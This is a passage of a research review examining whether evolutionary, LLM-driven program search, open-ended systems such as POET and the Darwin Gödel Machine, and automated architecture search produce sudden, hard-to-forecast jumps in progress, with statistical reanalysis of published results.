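Both optimizers should start from the same weights, use the same task, network and data, and be tuned with equal effort. Progress should be plotted against computation. A gradient update takes roughly as much computation as three evaluations of the network on the same data, so one update with 30 noisy copies takes about as much as ten gradient updates. Both curves should show the same held-out score for the current network. If one shows the best score so far, the other should too.

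Researchers need to measure the size and timing of gains separately, on each run, before averaging across runs. For size, they could report the largest gain within any 1% of the computing budget, as a share of the run's total gain. For timing, they could record when each run first reaches a chosen score and holds it, then report the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. They could also report how many runs never do, since leaving those out would make an unreliable optimizer look more reliable than it is.

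All this requires many seeds. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the one measured from four runs. With 100 runs, that range narrows to about 0.9 to 1.2 times.

No published study appears to meet this standard. Whitelam and colleagues ran enough repeats, but they used a smooth task and did not match computation or measure arrival times. Qiu and colleagues matched the number of evaluations but not the computation, since GRPO also calculates gradients, and they calculated variation from the final scores of four runs.

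Sparse parity would be a good place to start. The networks are small enough to train thousands of times, and gradient training has a well-documented plateau on this task. The mutation–gradient equivalence predicts that searches with very small mutations will show a similar drop in error, but that its timing will vary more across runs. Increasing the mutation size would then show the size at which the drop itself starts to change.

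## How does progress arrive when language models evolve programs?

Search over programs became much more useful once language models could write the variants. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known system of this kind. A person gives the system instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate and scores it, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. The system then repeats a cycle on its own. Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, describe the cycle in OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve:

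1. Choose a parent from the stored programs, sometimes at random and sometimes favoring high scores.
2. Put the parent's code in a prompt, along with some of the best programs and a few others for inspiration.
3. Have a language model write a new version.
4. Run the new program and score it.
5. Store it if it beats the stored program most similar to it, or if no similar program exists yet.
6. Go back to step 1.

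For step 5, OpenEvolve sorts programs into a grid by features such as running time and keeps one program per cell. A slow program with a new idea only has to beat other slow programs to be kept. Unlike autoresearch, OpenEvolve can therefore build on candidates that are worse than the current best. It also splits its programs among several "islands", which evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs.

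AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, known since 1969. It evolved a program that looks for multiplication methods by gradient training, and the necessary changes to that program took 15 mutations. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time. These results don't show how the searches progressed, but several groups have since examined the scores of every program along the way.

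### What does the language model add?

Older systems usually mutated programs by replacing a random part with randomly generated code. Systems that use a language model instead give it the task, the parent program's code and often its test results, and ask it for a better program.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, measured how much detailed test results help a model revise programs for contest problems. When the model saw the result of each test case and any error messages, it fully repaired a partly failing program on the next try 52% of the time. When it saw only the total score and the number of valid cases, the rate fell to 36%. The final scores also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

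A language model can also change several things at once. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks. In one edit, a model replaced a 14-sided polygon with two concentric seven-sided ones. Crossing a valley in a single edit like this shortens the wait for an improvement, but it may also make the step larger, because the search never tests the designs in between.

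Most edits were smaller, and the most common type adjusted numerical constants. Changes to a program's overall structure were rarer but had about 1.55 times the odds of improving the score.

### Frequent small gains or a few large ones?

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang and colleagues compared 15 language models on eight tasks, including planning routes, improving prompts, fitting equations and packing bins. They ran each model twice on each task, with 30 generations of ten candidates per run, for a total of 72,000 candidates. The strongest optimizers improved often, mostly by refining candidates that were already good, while weaker ones made sporadic gains and then stalled. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B were about equally good at planning a route through 60 cities when asked for an answer directly. But in the evolutionary search, Gemini kept improving its routes,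 while Mistral kept producing very different routes that were not much better.

Zhang and colleagues found that how often a run improved on its best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the model's direct ability did. This is partly expected, because all the runs on a task started from the same candidates, so a run with more improvements will usually finish higher. Their second experiment provides stronger evidence. They paired models with similar direct ability and varied the share of candidates written by the weaker refiner. On the route and bin-packing tasks, the results got steadily worse as that share increased.

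The study used models from families such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, which were old by 2026. If stronger models refine more steadily, newer models might produce smoother curves.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) came to what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Relay, Don't Route*, describing progress as a small number of discrete jumps instead of steady gains. They used two newer models, Qwen3.5-Flash and the stronger, more expensive Qwen3.5-Plus, and ran each ten times on each of three tasks, for 60 runs of 100 generations. The median run set only seven records. The first 20 generations produced 76% of the total improvement with Flash and 79% with Plus.

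The two studies mostly measure different things. Zhang and colleagues count a generation as a success if any of its ten candidates sets a record, whereas each generation in Luo and colleagues' runs has only one candidate. If we grouped 100 candidates with seven records among them into tens, up to seven of the ten groups could contain a record. The improvements by Zhang and colleagues' strong models were also frequent only in comparison with those by weak models. In both studies, most records came early. The number and timing of records don't show how large the gains were, so the seven records may not all be jumps.

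### How different is this from blind sampling?

Each generation in Luo and colleagues' runs tests one program, so we can compare 100 generations with 100 blind draws. Blind sampling would produce 5.2 records on average, 69% of them in the first 20 draws. The median over 60 runs was seven records, which is hard to explain by luck. The searches were therefore better than blind sampling at finding new records, but not by much.

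The 76% and 79% are shares of the improvement, not of the records, so the equivalent share for blind sampling depends on how the scores are distributed. With Gaussian scores, the best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. The first 20 draws therefore provide about 74% of the improvement over an average candidate. A poor starting program would raise that share, and a heavy upper tail would lower it. We would thus expect rapid early progress followed by a slowdown even if the model learned nothing from earlier results.

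| Measure | Blind sampling | Search with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Records in 100 candidates | 5.2 on average | 7 (median, Luo and colleagues) |
| Improvement from the first 20 of 100 candidates | About 74% with Gaussian scores | 76% and 79% (Luo and colleagues) |
| Records in 40 candidates | 4.3 on average | 7.4 on average (Xu and colleagues) |
| Median point at which the final best appears | Halfway | 49% of the way on contest problems, 75% on mathematics (Pelleriti and colleagues) |

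The clearest sign that the candidates improve is in the third row, which comes from FlashEvolve, Xu and colleagues' system for revising programs in short chains. Its first 12 or so programs, which didn't build on earlier chains, set 3.8 records, compared with 3.1 for blind sampling. The remaining 28 or so set another 3.6, compared with 1.2 for blind sampling. Building on earlier results therefore makes the most difference later in the run, when blind sampling sets few new records.

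The search method also affects the final score. Xu and colleagues gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars. Best-of-*N* sampling, which never revises a program, tested 96 programs per problem and scored 1,426 on the contests' performance scale. FlashEvolve tested 41 per problem and scored 1,542. On two other benchmarks, its lead over best-of-*N* was too small to rule out chance.

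In the same comparison, the researchers' version of ShinkaEvolve, a successor to AlphaEvolve, tested just 27 programs and scored 1,402. It includes stored programs in its prompts, which makes each new candidate expensive. In an earlier set of runs, FlashEvolve and a version of ShinkaEvolve scored about the same after ten programs each. ShinkaEvolve would therefore look more competitive on a graph of score against number of candidates than on a graph of score against cost.

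### Late gains

Most of the improvement comes early, but the best program often comes late. Phung and colleagues used OpenEvolve to write programs that help a planner find the optimal sequence of actions in seven domains, such as running an elevator or delivering packages. Most of the improvement came in the first five of 100 iterations, but in six of the domains the best program appeared at or after iteration 50, and in two of those at iterations 90 and 99. If later candidates were no better than earlier ones, the best program would appear that late in at least six of seven domains only about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the later candidates were better.

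In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, the final best program was typically six edits away from the starting program on mathematics and four on contest problems. Most of the 100 iterations therefore went into branches that did not lead to the final best program. The researchers call this pattern "jackpot-then-flat".

They also tested whether the late gains on mathematics required new ideas. They took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical constants with a standard method, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. On one geometry problem, the full run finished with a score of 0.521, while tuning an earlier program raised the score to 0.886.

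A mid-run program can therefore be much better than its score indicates, and developers can check this by tuning the program while the search is running. Unlike restricted loss, the measure of hidden progress in grokking, this test doesn't require knowledge of the finished result. If tuning gives a large gain, the search can probably reach a new record later, although the test doesn't show when it will. Fifteen programs are too few to say how reliable the test is.

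For each of 36 records, Pelleriti and colleagues also gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The median replay reached 76% of the record's score with a different program. They conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible, but this percentage measures the replay's total score, not its improvement over the parent program. If the parent had scored 90 and the record 100, a replay that scored 76 would be worse than the parent. Many of these records may therefore have been lucky draws, even if the prompt reliably led to a working program.

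### Returning to old programs

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, examined what language models do when nothing selects among their edits. They asked a model to mutate a short program, accepted any valid result, and repeated this 300 times. The programs were in a small language for moving an agent around a grid.

In 71% of 150 such chains, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs, whereas blind mutation produced about 270 per chain. The contrast was greater when the researchers compared only the programs' structure, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right. Most of the language-model chains had fewer than 20 different structures, compared with about 143 for blind mutation. One chain ended up alternating between two programs.

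The variety of programs depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications", chains averaged 269 different programs with 140 structures. When it asked for "a small mutation", they averaged 52 programs with fewer than two structures. Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning almost never repeated itself. However, Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each model and prompt in that comparison, and models may behave differently in ordinary programming languages.

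This kind of repetition could change how plateaus end. On a Royal Road plateau, the population keeps exploring until it finds a portal, but a model that returns to the same few programs may never find one, however long the search runs. A researcher might then end the plateau just by rewording the prompt, and the resulting improvement would look sudden on a graph.

Selection doesn't eliminate the repetition. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, about 30% of the lines that models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five iterations before. This proportion rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Part of the rise is expected, because the number of deleted lines that a new line could match keeps growing.

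A search can also repeat itself without reusing any code. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEAEVO* that programs that look different may use the same strategy, so scores alone may not reveal that the strategy is exhausted. Their system has the model describe each program's strategy in words, groups similar strategies and periodically tells the model which ones seem exhausted. This improved results by an average of 20.6% on four computer-systems tasks. At least some plateaus therefore result from a narrow search rather than from the difficulty of the problem.

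### What can a forecaster predict?

An early lead poorly predicts which run will win. In *Relay, Don't Route*, Luo and colleagues ranked the ten cheap-model runs on each task at several points and compared those rankings with the final one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the early order matched the final order, and 0 would mean the early order was uninformative.

Even blind runs would have some correlation, because a record set early may still stand at the end. If every run draws *N* candidates from the same distribution, the rank correlation between the best of the first *K* and the final best is

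$$\rho = \frac{3K}{2N+K}$$

| Generation | Measured correlation with the final ranking | Blind sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The measured correlations are close to the blind ones, and with 30 runs even the gap at generation 10 could easily be due to chance. On some tasks, the early correlations were negative. A run that is ahead halfway through has a higher score to build on, but there is little sign that it will improve faster from then on. A developer who keeps only the early leader would therefore often discard the run that would have finished best.

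Averages are much easier to predict. Xu and colleagues ran two versions of FlashEvolve on ten problems, three times each, with up to 1.8 million tokens per problem.

| Tokens per problem | 150,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashEvolve | 1,407 | 1,508 | 1,557 | 1,602 | 1,672 |
| Without early stopping | 1,395 | 1,453 | 1,506 | 1,547 | 1,602 |

Between 300,000 and 1.2 million tokens, each doubling of the budget added 41 to 53 points. Extrapolating from the last doubling to 1.8 million tokens would have given predictions of about 1,628 and 1,571, both too low by less than 3%.

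Results on a single problem can be far less predictable than this average. On one contest problem, three runs of FlashEvolve scored 1,727, 1,815 and 1,884, and then three more runs with the same method all scored zero. Over all the experiments, nine of its 18 runs on this problem scored zero. In those runs, no program passed any test case, so all the programs had equal scores, and FlashEvolve kept returning to the first one and stopping after two tries.

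Xu and colleagues also tried to predict when further attempts would be worthwhile, with a rule that used past runs and the current run's results to estimate the expected gain per token. On ten recent contests, it did worse than the other searches in the comparison, including one that stopped after two or three tries without improvement. A better rule might succeed, but this result suggests that a run's recent scores are of little use for predicting its next gain.

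Even a correct forecast of the search's own score may not predict how well the program will work elsewhere. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve's public score improved while its rating on hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve's rating on the same tests rose by 1,606 points. In the planning experiments, the elevator domain improved the most during the search, but the final program solved only four of 30 new elevator tasks, compared with 20 for the best standard method.

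Forecasts also become unreliable if a different model takes over the search. Luo and colleagues had a cheap model search until its progress slowed, then gave a selection of its programs to a stronger one. On a problem of packing circles into a square, this combination averaged 2.54. The stronger model alone scored 2.45 for the same budget, and the cheap model alone scored 2.32. On a scheduling task, however, the cheap model alone outscored the stronger one, 3,874 to 3,722.

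## Does open-ended search make advances harder to foresee?

Most program searches optimize one fixed score. Researchers design open-ended search to keep producing new and useful things without a single fixed goal, and it often stores candidates that score well below the best one. If an advance can develop from one of these low-scoring candidates, someone watching the scores may not foresee it.

### When the score points the wrong way

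Keeping inferior candidates makes sense on a deceptive task, where a search has to go through lower scores to succeed. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes a definition by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, in which a deceptive objective misleads a search by "actively pointing the wrong way". Suppose a robot in a maze scores higher the closer it finishes to the exit, measured in a straight line. A robot that drives into a dead end two meters from the exit scores better than one that starts along the correct route and stops ten meters away. A search that favors high scores will keep the first robot and discard the second. The second is a stepping stone, a candidate with little value itself whose descendants can succeed.

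Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignores the distance to the exit. It evolves neural networks that steer the robot, and it scores each one by how far its finishing point *x* is from the nearest finishing points of other robots:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest finishing point among those of the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual in their time. Once many robots have finished in the dead ends, finishing there scores very low, so the search spreads into the rest of the maze.

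On a strongly deceptive maze, objective-based search, which rewards closeness to the exit, succeeded in three of 40 runs. Choosing parents at random succeeded in four, and novelty search succeeded in 39. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), objective-based search and random search both failed in all 100 runs.

Novelty search made success much more likely, but the time it took still varied a lot. The 39 successful runs took 35,109 evaluations on average, with a standard deviation of 30,236, or 86% of the mean. That is close to the 100% expected when waiting for a single event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. On an easier maze that novelty search and the distance-based search both always solved, novelty search was three times as fast. Its standard deviation there was 112% of the mean, compared with 86% for the distance-based search.

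The success can also look more or less sudden depending on the measure. The shortest distance any robot has come to the exit could stay flat for a long time and then drop, while the share of the maze that robots have reached grows throughout the search. That share would give some warning, but only because the maze is enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls, robots could score as novel by wandering outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only five of 100 runs.

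### Changing the obstacle course

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a system that searches for problems as well as solutions. Each problem is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own neural network to control the walker. The program repeats three steps:

1. Mutate courses that their walkers can already handle, and keep new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, with a preference for unusual courses.
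2. Train each walker on its own course, using evolution strategies.
3. Try the walkers on one another's courses, and replace a walker if another does better on its course.

In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. The program transferred a copy to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up. The program then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Someone trying to improve walking on flat ground would have had no obvious reason to add stumps.

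Wang, Lehman and colleagues tested whether the detours were necessary by training new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved. A walker needed 230 points to succeed, but the best of five runs reached only 39.6 on rough ground, 17.9 on wide gaps and 13.6 on high stumps. Falling lost a walker 100 points, so these walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles.

A stronger baseline trained agents on flat ground first, then on gradually harder courses leading up to each target, using as many training steps as POET had needed. It often solved courses in the lowest of three difficulty classes but failed on the harder two. Without transfers between courses, POET itself solved none in the hardest class.

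These comparisons favor POET to some extent, because the targets were courses it had already solved. The researchers say that POET can't guarantee success on a course picked in advance, and that there is no way to predict where and when stepping stones will appear.

Overall progress was more regular than this suggests. All three runs solved courses in every difficulty class, taking an average of 638 iterations after a course's creation in the lowest class, 1,180 in the middle and 2,178 in the highest. In each run, the program considered about 19,000 replacements and made roughly half of them, so useful transfers were common. A forecaster who had seen one run could probably have predicted roughly how hard the courses would get in the next, but not which courses would appear or which walker would supply a missing skill.

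### A definition that includes surprise

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to an observer. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error when predicting the system's output at time *T* from everything it produced up to time *t*. The system is novel if, for every output, a later one is harder to predict from the same history:

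$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if a longer history always makes a given future output easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A television showing random noise isn't open-ended, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels may stay novel, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

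Under this definition, an open-ended system must be harder to predict the further ahead we look. Hughes and colleagues describe such systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design". We therefore can't count their unpredictability as a separate finding about how search behaves. Researchers can test whether a particular system meets the definition and measure how fast prediction errors grow for abilities that people care about.

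The definition also doesn't imply large jumps. Suppose a system produces one design a week, and each design is equally likely to match the previous score or beat it by two points. The best forecast adds one point a week, and after the observer has seen *t* designs, its expected squared error for design *T* is *T* − *t*. This error is larger for designs further in the future and shrinks as the observer sees more designs. The system is therefore open-ended forever for an observer who cares only about the score, even though the score never rises by more than two points at once.

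The definition also doesn't require a search-based optimizer. Besides POET, Hughes and colleagues' examples include two systems that learned by gradient training. One is AlphaGo, which plays Go, and the other is AdA, an agent that learned to handle a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period. They exclude language models trained on a fixed dataset, because an observer could eventually learn to predict everything in the dataset.

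### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea of stepping stones to coding agents. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues started it with one simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the program chose an agent from its archive. It could choose any archived agent but favored those that had high scores and had produced few new versions. The chosen agent studied its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The program archived the new version as long as it could still edit code, even if it scored poorly.

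On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, the score rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks. The winning lineage included two agents, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Many later innovations also descended from a single agent, number 24.

Both observations need some caution. The program tested most agents on 60 tasks or fewer. With so few tasks, a score can have a standard error of about six points, so a small dip may not be a real loss of ability. Any search that favors high scorers will also tend to produce a few agents with many descendants. Agent 24's importance became clear only after other agents had built on it.

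Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that each lacked one part. They also used Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

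The last row is the paper's main test of open-ended exploration, but it is a weak baseline because one bad change becomes the starting point for everything that follows. The version that always builds on the best agent is a fairer comparison, and the archive version scores about ten points higher than it on SWE-bench and eight points higher on Polyglot.

The published histories cover one SWE-bench run of the full system and one run of each version in the last two rows. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of consistent results, but with only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 14 points.

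We can learn even less about jumps from so few runs. If a single run contains a large jump, such jumps could still occur in as few as 5% of runs. Even if three out of three runs contained one, the true share could be as low as 37%. To estimate when an innovation like agent 24's tends to arrive, researchers would need dozens of complete histories.

### Better search or a better model?

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to an agent's language model from changes to its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues put other models into its first and final agents without rerunning the search.

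| Test | Model in the agent | First agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Full Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Full Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Full Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

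On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first agent helped more than the whole 80-iteration search. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the search's improvements generalize across models, but with either Claude model, the evolved scaffold solved only about three more of the 225 Polyglot tasks than the first agent's scaffold.

On SWE-bench, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no better than its predecessor in the first agent but 9.5 points better in the final one. A developer who tested the new model in the first agent would have seen no progress, then a gain of 40 points after switching to the final agent. The developer could not have predicted that gain from the search's history or the model's first score.

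*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) provides better data, with twelve runs for each combination of method, model and test. On Polyglot tasks that the search didn't use, the starting agent scored 22.0% with GPT-4o and 57.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's new search method added 6.4 points with GPT-4o and 7.8 with Claude, while switching from GPT-4o to Claude added 35.4 points, about five times as much. On an easier test, HumanEval+, the two models started only 1.1 points apart and the search added 4 to 6 points.

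The final Polyglot scores from this method had a standard deviation of about four points across runs. But the unmodified starting agent's score varied by 2.5 to 2.8 points, so a good part of the apparent variation between searches came from something other than the searches themselves, such as noisy testing. Apart from the first step, Darzi and colleagues report scores only at the start and end of the search, so their data don't show how large the jumps were.

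### The successors in 2026

Later systems changed how the search picks its stepping stones. An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore counts the tasks solved and failed by an agent and all its descendants. As Darzi and colleagues implement it, the program draws a random number for each agent from a distribution with mean

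$$\frac{1+n_s}{2+n_s+n_f}$$

where *n*ₛ is the number of successes and *n*_f the number of failures. It then builds on the agent with the highest draw. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and has no children, while agent B solves only 24 but has a child that solves 40. The means are 0.50 for A and 0.53 for B, so the program will usually prefer B despite its lower score. This uses the evidence of a good stepping stone sooner, but it still has to wait for descendants to provide that evidence.

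The reported scores have risen quickly. Darzi and colleagues cite 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a 60-task version of SWE-bench, and 78.3% for *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which also scored 93.3% on Polyglot. The two systems used different language models, so we can't attribute the 21.6-point gap to better search without knowing how each model scored in its starting agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that, after a switch to GPT-5, an agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine matched the best human-designed agents with a score of 57.0% on SWE-bench Lite, another version of the benchmark.

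*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets each agent rewrite the procedure that sets what kind of change it should make, which was fixed in the original system. The researchers ran each method five times, for 100 iterations per run, on the task of predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper.

| Method | Median test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.59–0.75 |
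| Without an archive | 0.00 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Without self-improvement | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |

With only five runs, a standard bootstrap interval for the median covers roughly the worst run to the best, so the full system probably scored at least 0.59 every time. Without the archive, at least three runs scored zero, while the best reached about 0.56. In these runs, storing inferior candidates in the archive made the final result more predictable because the search no longer depended on one lineage avoiding a dead end.

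As in the Qwen2.5 experiments, part of the rise from zero came from learning the answer format. If accepted and rejected papers were equally common, fixing the format alone could make the score jump from zero to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

In a separate experiment on grading mathematics solutions, the original improvement procedure made no progress in a typical run of 50 iterations, while procedures carried over from earlier runs on other tasks made substantial progress. A lack of progress is therefore weak evidence that a system can't improve at a task, since a better improvement procedure may already exist elsewhere. The researchers say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

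### Changing the goal but keeping gradients

Open-ended systems often change the task as well as the way they search for solutions. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, studied changing tasks in a system trained with PPO, a gradient-based method. Teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite reward. The agents received no direct reward for using the objects.

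| New strategy | Approximate games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers climb in using ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | Later still |

The opponents changed while the reward rule stayed the same. Seekers had little to gain from moving a ramp until the hiders built shelters. The shelters made ramps valuable, and gradient training could then improve the seekers' use of them.

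The gaps between the strategies whose timing is known were 75 million, 10 million and 270 million games, so the earlier gaps gave little help in predicting the next. Baker and colleagues expected the locked ramps to be the final stage, and the last two strategies surprised them. They knew the system well, but their informal forecast failed even though the system used no search-based optimizer.

The surprise doesn't show that the agents' abilities changed abruptly. The phases are labels for kinds of behavior, and each could develop over millions of games. Average reward is a poor measure of progress because it can stay flat if both teams improve equally. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far the agents moved objects and how many they locked. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) has the same difficulty because its evaluators evolve along with the agents. If the test changes during the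 run, measuring how much the agents have improved requires a separate fixed test.

The sequence was similar across three seeds, but it depended on the setup. With less variety in the starting layouts, fewer strategies appeared. Runs with the two smallest batch sizes never reached the locked-ramp stage. Someone forecasting the next strategy would therefore need to know both the optimizer and these settings.

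POET and hide-and-seek together help separate the effect of the goal from that of the optimizer. POET's comparisons all used evolution strategies and varied only the courses on which the walkers trained, and this determined whether the walkers could solve the hardest courses. In hide-and-seek, agents trained with gradients developed unexpected strategies as their opponents changed. For this kind of surprise, whether the goals change therefore seems to matter more than whether the optimizer uses gradients.

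Neither experiment compares the two optimizers directly. To do so, researchers could train hide-and-seek teams with PPO and with random mutations, against both fixed and learning opponents, and record when each strategy first appears across many seeds. If new strategies appeared at similarly scattered times under both methods when the opponents were learning, the optimizer would have little effect on how hard those strategies are to predict.

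## Does automated architecture search produce leaps?

Architecture search usually looks for a better network to solve a fixed problem, whereas the hide-and-seek agents faced new problems whenever their opponents learned something. An architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers, connections and memory. Testing a new one usually means training it, so architecture search is an outer loop with gradient training inside. People have some reason to expect leaps from this search, because a few architectures, above all the transformer, changed the field.

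An architecture search has three parts. The search space is the set of designs that the program can propose. The search method chooses which to try next. Performance estimation predicts how good a design would be at full size, usually by training a small version of it for a short time. The search space and performance estimation can matter more for leaps than the search method, which gets most of the attention. If the space contains only similar designs, no method can find a large gain, and if the estimate is poor, an apparent leap may not be real.

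### Small steps in narrow spaces

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le trained one network to propose designs for another. After training 12,800 candidates, their best image classifier had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than a comparable human design. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar compared such methods with random search. Random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on an image benchmark and a language benchmark. People had designed those search spaces so that most candidates would work fairly well, which left little room for a better search method to improve the results.

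*AutoML-Zero* (Real et al., 2020) searched a far wider space. The system evolved whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, starting with empty programs, and rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradients. The best accuracy rose in steps as the programs gained inventions such as gradient descent and a nonlinear activation function. Random search did poorly because almost all programs in that space are useless. The steps were large partly because the search started from empty programs, and people already knew the main inventions. A search that starts from a well-tuned modern network has much less room for gains of that size.

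### A steady count of discoveries

Language models can now propose architectures as code, so the search is no longer limited to a fixed list of options. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, which proposes designs, trains them, analyzes the results and uses the analysis in later proposals. An earlier version was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*.

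The system worked on linear attention. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, which takes less computation but loses information. The baseline was DeltaNet, a linear-attention design.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. The researchers retrained about 150 of those at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the existing designs at that size. They then trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 0.97 points above DeltaNet across 14 tests, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, averaged 0.34 points above DeltaNet.

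The number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, which Xu and colleagues interpret as breakthroughs growing steadily with compute. But a count of designs that beat a fixed baseline doesn't measure how fast the best design improves. Suppose every experiment had the same 6% chance of success. The count would rise in a straight line even if the thousandth design were no better on average than the first. Blind sampling would produce about 105 successes in 1,773 trials, but only about eight designs better than all earlier ones.

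The score that guided the search can't settle the matter either. It is the average of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\right]$$

The first two parts measure improvement over the baseline, and the third is a language model's score for the design. The function σ flattens large values. It turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, so equal raw gains add 0.15, then 0.07, then 0.03. A late leap in loss or benchmark scores would therefore look small on the fitness curve. After about 900 experiments, the fitness of the top 50 designs rose more slowly, although their loss and benchmark scores kept improving.

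ASI-Arch would miss a very large leap, because it discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below the baseline. This is a sensible precaution, since such a low loss probably means that the network has access to the text it is supposed to predict, but it would also reject a real advance of that size. The lowest loss among the 105 designs was only about 6% below the baseline.

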